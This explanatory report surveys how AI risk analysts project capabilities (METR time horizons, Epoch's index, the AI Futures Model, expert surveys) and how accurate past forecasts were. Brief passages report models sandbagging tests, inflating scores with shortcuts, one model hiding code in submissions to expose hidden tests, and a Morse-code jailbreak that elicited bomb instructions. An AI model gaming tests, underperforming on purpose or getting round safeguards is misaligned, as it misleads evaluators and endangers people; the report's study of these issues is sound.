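# How analysts forecast AI capabilities and test those forecasts against what could go wrong

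## What AI risk analysts try to anticipate

AI risk analysis is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause damage, how likely that damage is and how bad it would be. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing software and operating a computer. Analysts work in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in research organisations such as RAND and METR, and in the companies that build the systems. They project what AI systems will be able to do in the coming months and years, and look for ways things could go wrong as those capabilities develop, including how precautions could fail.

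Forecasts of AI capabilities and accounts of what could go wrong are not much use without each other. For example, a projection that AI systems will soon write better software doesn't tell analysts whether anyone will get hurt. They also can't easily act on a detailed story about a cyberattack run by an AI system without some idea of when a system could carry it out.

### Capability, hazard, harm and risk

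Analysts distinguish between capabilities, hazards, harms and risks, though people often call all of these "risks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England, defines a *capability* as what a system can do and how well it does it under given conditions. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that yields a score. A *hazard* is a source of possible damage, a *harm* is the damage done, and *risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

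The difference between hazard and risk is older than AI. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated it with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone. Someone crossing it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. They wrote the relation as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and concluded that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as people like, but never zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not.

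An AI model that scores very high on a test of finding software flaws could contribute to damage, because attackers use such flaws to break into computers. But the score doesn't show who will use the model, what they will attack or how much they could destroy once inside. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what models can do. The researchers instead treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, which maps a causal path from hazard to harm and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

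Cooke, introducing disaster research to forecasters, lists four factors that a risk forecast has to include besides the hazard itself: exposure (who or what is in the way), vulnerability (how easily it breaks), people's capacity to cope, and their response when the event comes. An earthquake that would hurt nobody in an empty desert is a disaster under a village of badly built houses with no warning system. Likewise, a model that finds software flaws poses less risk to firms that repair their flaws within days than to a hospital running programs that nobody has updated for years.

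What a system can do also differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. A dangerous ability causes harm only if the system or its user exercises it, so Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask for tests of both ability and propensity in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 specialists. Ordinary benchmarks can miss propensity. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

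Test scores can overstate or understate a model's capability. Models sometimes inflate their scores by using shortcuts to find the right answers to multiple-choice questions. In experiments, they have also performed below their real ability during tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. If a sound test shows that a model cannot find software flaws at all, analysts can nearly rule out one path to harm. A high score leaves that path open, and analysts still have to estimate how likely anyone is to take it.

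### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? The analyst writes the answers as a table with one row per scenario. Row *i* holds a description of the scenario (*sᵢ*), its probability (*pᵢ*) and a measure of the damage (*xᵢ*), and the risk is the whole table:

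*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Strike out the column of probabilities and what remains is the hazard.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten risk to "probability times consequence", as many people do. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death, but a sensible government would prepare for them differently. Kaplan and Garrick instead sort the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which gives the probability of suffering at least each level of damage. Plotting these probabilities as a curve shows whether the danger lies in frequent small losses or in a rare enormous one.

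The method needs probabilities for events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, which people count over repeated trials, from probability, which measures confidence. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The same scale works for a horse race or a reactor accident. On this view, a shortage of data is the reason to use probabilities.

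Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, complained that no table could list the infinite number of possible scenarios, and that the ones to fear are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a row *N* + 1, labelled "other", with its own probability. They argued that the analyst always has some evidence about this row, namely that nothing in it has happened yet, since anything that had would already have its own row.

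A record of safe operation is much weaker evidence of future safety for AI than for reactors. If a reactor stays the same, engineers can use years of safe operation to help predict the next year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a record without accidents mostly covers less capable systems than the ones people are worried about.

### Deep uncertainty

Sometimes there is no agreed answer to the second question, or even to the first. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term for cases where experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. The DMDU Society, the professional association for this work, adds disagreement about which consequences to consider.

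In the milder case, Kwakkel (2017) notes, the parties to a decision may be able to list plausible futures even when they cannot agree how likely each one is. The pace of AI progress to 2030 seems to fit this description. Bengio and colleagues write that progress could level off, slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Few would dispute that list, but there is no agreement on the odds. Experts also disagree about the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI systems within several years. Song and colleagues reported in 2025 that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but worried about how severe it would be. Averaging those views would produce an estimate that hardly any of the experts consulted believe.

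In the more severe case, analysts have no list of possible outcomes. *Levels of Uncertainty* (2021), a blog post that summarises a four-level scale, puts "a known range of outcomes" at level 3 and an "unknown future" at level 4, where people know only that there are things they do not know. Song and colleagues give a small AI example, in which one system consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Every tester had listed the general risk that users would get round the safeguards, but evidently none had listed this method.

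Where analysts can list the possible futures, planners can decide in advance what to do in each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, compares this with military planning, in which defence staffs prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Where analysts cannot list the futures, Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row at least acknowledges that the table is incomplete, but nobody can write an emergency plan for "other". Governments can instead watch for surprises and keep the ability to change course quickly.

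### The evidence dilemma

Uncertainty about AI risks creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, on limited evidence, they may impose ineffective or harmful measures, but the harm they want to prevent may occur while they wait for conclusive evidence.

Acting early and waiting are both risky. Rules written early can miss later advances. Several governments, for example, tied safety requirements to the amount of computing power that developers use to train a model. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a threshold on training does not capture. Waiting is risky because the technology moves quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws take years. Outsiders also see less than developers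 do, because leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public, and tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly.

The UN's scientific panel on AI warned of the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chaired the International AI Safety Report and sat on the planning committee for the Singapore Consensus.

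Because of this dilemma, Song and colleagues call for *prospective risk analysis* of harms that have not happened yet or that could take many forms. The analyst reasons forward from causes to possible damage instead of counting past accidents. The techniques they list include scenario analysis, structured collection of expert judgement, and the diagrams engineers use to trace how one failure leads to another. Such methods have long been used in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and aircraft control, and they played a part in the debates over smoking and the ozone layer, but in 2025 few people were applying them to AI. They do not remove the dilemma, since the evidence they provide comes sooner but is weaker. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the analysis is right.

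### The annual-testing plan

The methods are easier to compare with an example. Suppose a regulator examines each leading developer's models once a year and relies on that result until the next examination. Under this annual-testing plan, developers know what to expect and the regulator has time to test properly. But Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems with transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Analysts should therefore ask how a dangerous capability could be in use for months without the regulator knowing.

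Kaplan and Garrick describe a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, and he would have been reasoning correctly from what he knew. A regulator relying on a clean test result from ten months ago may likewise be reasoning correctly but unaware of a danger.

Analysts can approach the question in four ways, which people easily confuse. A *forecast* gives a probability or a range for a statement that will later prove true or false. Here it would be the percentage chance that at least one leading developer uses a model with the dangerous capability before its next examination. Anyone can check at the end of the year whether this happened.

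A *scenario* is a causal account of how the future could unfold, with or without a probability. For example, a developer passes its examination, improves the model a few months later, and uses the new version inside the company, where no outsider sees it. The regulator can use this scenario for a *stress test*, which checks whether the plan would still work if those events happened. The test can be worth doing even if they never occur.

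In a *premortem*, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. A regulator's staff might suppose that a dangerous capability was in use for months and nobody told them, then list possible reasons, good and bad. A *failure hypothesis* is one of those reasons, stated precisely enough for evidence to count against it. One example is that developers add dangerous capabilities between examinations without reporting the changes. An inspector could test this by comparing a developer's records of changes with its reports to the regulator.

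Analysts start by projecting capability trends and checking how accurate earlier projections were. They then build scenarios, run premortems and search systematically for hazards. They turn the possible failures they find into hypotheses and test them. They estimate the likelihood and severity of the failures that testing doesn't rule out, and report the results to the people who have to decide.

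## How AI capability trends are projected forward

Under the annual-testing plan, the regulator's result starts to go out of date on the day of the test. The faster AI systems improve, the sooner it becomes outdated, so analysts need to project how quickly they will improve. They can extend a trend in test results, ask experts, or model the inputs that drive progress, such as computing power and research.

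### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks give a percentage score, which is hard to project because a gain from 60% to 80% on one test doesn't translate to any other test, and no score can pass 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing models with people instead. An AI system's *50% time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. This differs from the time the system itself spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

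METR starts with how long people take to complete each task. Its current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a typical task had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate.

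METR then runs the AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the probability *p* that the system completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of the task's length lowers it by *β*. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*). If *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) draws attention to this gap, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on a system. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates.

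A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

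### The growth rate

On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of leading models fall near a straight line when METR plots them against release dates. That means exponential growth. If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Choosing *d*, the doubling time, is the hard part. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current tasks, gives three estimates of *d*, each from a fit with a different start date. The last column of the table below converts each estimate into annual growth.

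| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Starting the trend fit at a later date captures recent acceleration but leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no uncertainty range for the 89-day figure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by October 2026 METR's fit to data from 2023 onward had a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Even that interval allows for 5-fold to 11-fold growth in a year.

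The choice of doubling time can move a forecast by years. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in the original study. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is six and a half doublings longer. Models would reach that length in early 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 if it doubles every four.

Between annual examinations, the time horizon grows about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months (2^(12/7)), and 8-fold if it doubles every four (2^(12/4)). Six months after an examination, it has already grown 1.8-fold or 2.8-fold. The regulator would have to test once per doubling time to keep its latest result within a factor of two of the current time horizon. This calculation assumes that the developers the regulator examines keep up with the overall trend, and it does not show whether the longer tasks are dangerous.

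### Where the time horizon becomes unreliable

METR's method worked best when models failed many of its tasks. METR's data file lists Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which the model's success rate drops to half. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on 5 of those.

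Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, so anyone extending the trend into 2027 has to start from a model released in the first half of 2026.

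The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the current set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though METR fitted both trends to mostly the same models.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with the fitted curve, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially. But leading models passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of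 the rapid growth in the later fits may reflect the measuring scale more than improvement in the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into a single scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is:

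score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If one model took an easy test and a medium test, and another took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test put all three on the same scale. Analysts can therefore add harder benchmarks as models outgrow the old ones.

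The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit. The website Globaia explains that Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks. Unlike a time horizon of two hours, an ECI of 150 doesn't give a reader any idea of what a model can do.

Epoch AI analyzed data up to the start of September 2026 and found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, leading models improve by the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 about every 17 months. The trend is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier kinds of model had improved by only 6 points a year.

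Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record, 174, in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line had put the best model of mid-November at about 168, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174, so the score was at the very top of the range. Even if the trend is unchanged, about one new record in twenty should be above the range, so a single score is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

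Epoch AI builds that range by refitting the line 500 times on resampled data and adding the usual scatter of models around it. The range can't account for a change in the trend itself, and the trend has already changed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change at April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. The line for the older kind of model reaches only about 146 when extended to November 2026. An analyst with only the earlier scores could have fitted the line well and still missed most of the progress that followed.

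### Saturation, contamination and real work

Both trends depend on tests that models can still fail. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the extremely difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A far better model could gain almost nothing on any of them. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

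The ECI delays this problem but doesn't solve it. As *C* rises far above *D* in the formula, the expected score levels off near 100%, so the benchmark provides little information about the strongest models. Their ECI scores then depend on the few benchmarks that are still hard. Epoch AI's 90% range is about 3 points wide for o3, from April 2025, and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

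*Contamination* means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used sets of tests. Contamination can make a trend steeper, because an old test is more likely to be in the training data of newer models. Testers respond by writing new questions every month, generating them when the test runs or keeping them secret.

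Even a sound test may differ from the work people care about. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite result, while real jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, and warns against comparing them with the work of someone who knows the project. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

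AI may also be improving faster at software tasks with clear answers than at work that takes human judgement to assess. Developers improve models through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that this works best where a computer can do the scoring. All of METR's tasks could be scored that way.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee. This result comes from one small employer and may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to treat a projected score as a forecast of when AI will do a job.

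### Projecting from inputs

Analysts use models driven by inputs to try to estimate what would happen if investment fell or research sped up, which a trend line cannot show. The simplest of these models relate benchmark scores to *compute*, the amount of calculation used in training. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared methods that predict a score directly from compute or release date with two-step methods. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, such as the common factor behind many benchmark results, and then convert it into a score on a particular test.

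Compute is attractive as an input because chip production and investment are easier to project than scientific ideas. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But developers also find ways to get more from the same compute, which researchers call *algorithmic progress*. Analysts often combine the two as *effective compute*:

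*E* = *C* × *S*

Here *C* is the compute used in training, and *S* is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each unit of compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress raises efficiency about sixfold a year. If so, developers can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A projection based on compute alone would wrongly rate the later models as less capable.

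Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

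If outsiders overestimated the compute behind recent models, they probably also underestimated algorithmic progress. Researchers such as Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms the improvement that compute can't explain, so their estimates of algorithmic progress depend on accurate compute figures. Anthropic is only one developer, though, and it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

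Kaplan also shows why the first stage of training alone is a poor guide to a model's final capabilities. In that stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its errors with a number called *loss*. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for what reinforcement learning adds later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss that scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5.

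Algorithmic progress makes a threshold go out of date when a regulator uses training compute to decide which models to examine. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed lowering one such threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, this tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to try out new algorithms. If the supply of chips changes, algorithmic progress may change too, so analysts who treat compute and algorithms as separate trends can get their forecasts wrong.

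### The AI Futures Model

AI systems now do some of the research that improves them, which makes progress partly its own input. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is the most detailed public attempt to represent this. A user supplies projections of compute and of the number of human researchers. The model then simulates a leading AI developer through time, repeating the same steps:

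1. It adds up the coding labour of people and AI systems.
2. It combines that labour with the compute available for experiments, to get the rate at which the developer can run experiments. More of one input only partly makes up for a shortage of the other.
3. It multiplies this rate by *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The result is the total research effort.
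4. Research effort raises software efficiency, but each further gain is harder to find than the last.
5. Software efficiency times training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI systems are at coding and research taste. Those systems do the work in the next round.

In simplified form, research effort is *R* = *T* × *F*(*L*, *X*), where *T* is taste, *L* is coding labour, *X* is compute for experiments and *F* is the function that combines *L* and *X*.

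The simulation passes through three stages. In the first, AI systems take over more of the coding until they can replace all of the developer's programmers. In the second, their research taste improves until they can replace its researchers too. In the third, AI systems carry out the research themselves, and the simulation estimates how quickly they surpass people at everything else. Forecasters run it many times with different assumptions, which produces a range of dates for each stage.

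METR's time horizon connects the simulation to real data. Forecasters have to choose how long a horizon an AI system needs before it can replace the programmers, and whether each doubling of the horizon will take less effective compute than the one before. Both choices greatly affect the forecast dates, and both concern horizons far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. The model therefore relies on a large extrapolation, and every weakness in the tasks used to measure shorter horizons carries over into it.

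The other crux is whether the loop speeds up or fades. If the difficulty of finding software efficiency gains grows faster than the research effort from AI systems, progress slows even with excellent AI researchers. Otherwise, each round is quicker than the last. Experiments may also become a bottleneck. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even instant coding would only double its speed.

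Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This share doesn't directly measure how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people supervise it, or larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead.

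METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but it omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. For now, analysts outside the companies have to use a rough guess for the most important part of the model.

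### Expert surveys

Analysts can also survey researchers, which doesn't require anyone to specify how progress works. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Assuming that science continues without major disruption, respondents were asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Averaging the probability curves fitted to each person's answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

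Grace and colleagues collected the answers in 2023, two years before they published the journal article and before the first reasoning models came out. A survey the year before had put the 50% point at 2060, 13 years later than the 2023 survey did. The 2023 survey is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers believe in late 2026.

The wording of the question matters about as much. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked others how likely it was within a fixed number of years. Both versions should produce the same probability curve, but answers to the second tended to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the event stays the same.

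Changing the description of the event has a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues also asked about the *full automation of labour*, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for that was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider only whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation". A planner who quotes either date should therefore include the question respondents were asked.

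## How accurate AI capability forecasts have been

Today's forecasts of AI capabilities can differ by decades. It is too early to score them, but there are enough earlier forecasts to check. Recent forecasters mostly expected AI systems to gain capabilities more slowly than they did, while forecasts of what people would do with those systems have erred in both directions.

### Scoring a forecast

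A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. But calibration alone is a low standard. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

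The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question, it squares the difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose one forecaster sees an 80% chance that a model will pass a test by December, and another sees a 60% chance:

- If the model passes, they score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
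- If it fails, they score (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The rule also encourages honesty, because someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sound, because events that a forecaster rightly thought 10% likely will sometimes happen. Scorers therefore need averages over many questions, which take years to collect. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from the website Metaculus in 2019, but only 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.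 A forecast that machines will do all human work by 2047 will take two decades to score and will provide only one data point.

Forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together. If progress speeds up, a dozen forecasts of benchmark scores can all be too low for the same reason. Counting them as a dozen independent errors exaggerates how much evidence they provide about forecasting accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

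The largest public test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about world affairs. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

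The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
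| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. The experts were less surprised by the results on all four questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of 38, which included questions on climate technology and weapons.

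Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result is therefore weaker evidence for extending AI trends than it first appears.

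### The expert panel and Todd's review

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which tracks forecasts of AI progress over time from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of these forecasts with what happened. The table below includes LEAP questions and a revenue forecast from that review.

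| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
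| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd also expected the time horizon to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

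AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem and had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

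Todd's review is informal and assesses Todd's own forecasts along with other people's. It covers about 18 months of unusually fast progress. The outcome fell within the stated range for three of Todd's five formal forecasts, and the other two forecasts were much too low, but five forecasts are too few to judge calibration.

### Predictions that came too early

Historically, the best-known errors have been overestimates of AI progress. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive lists predictions that failed or are still open, but none that came true, so it can't show how common failures were.

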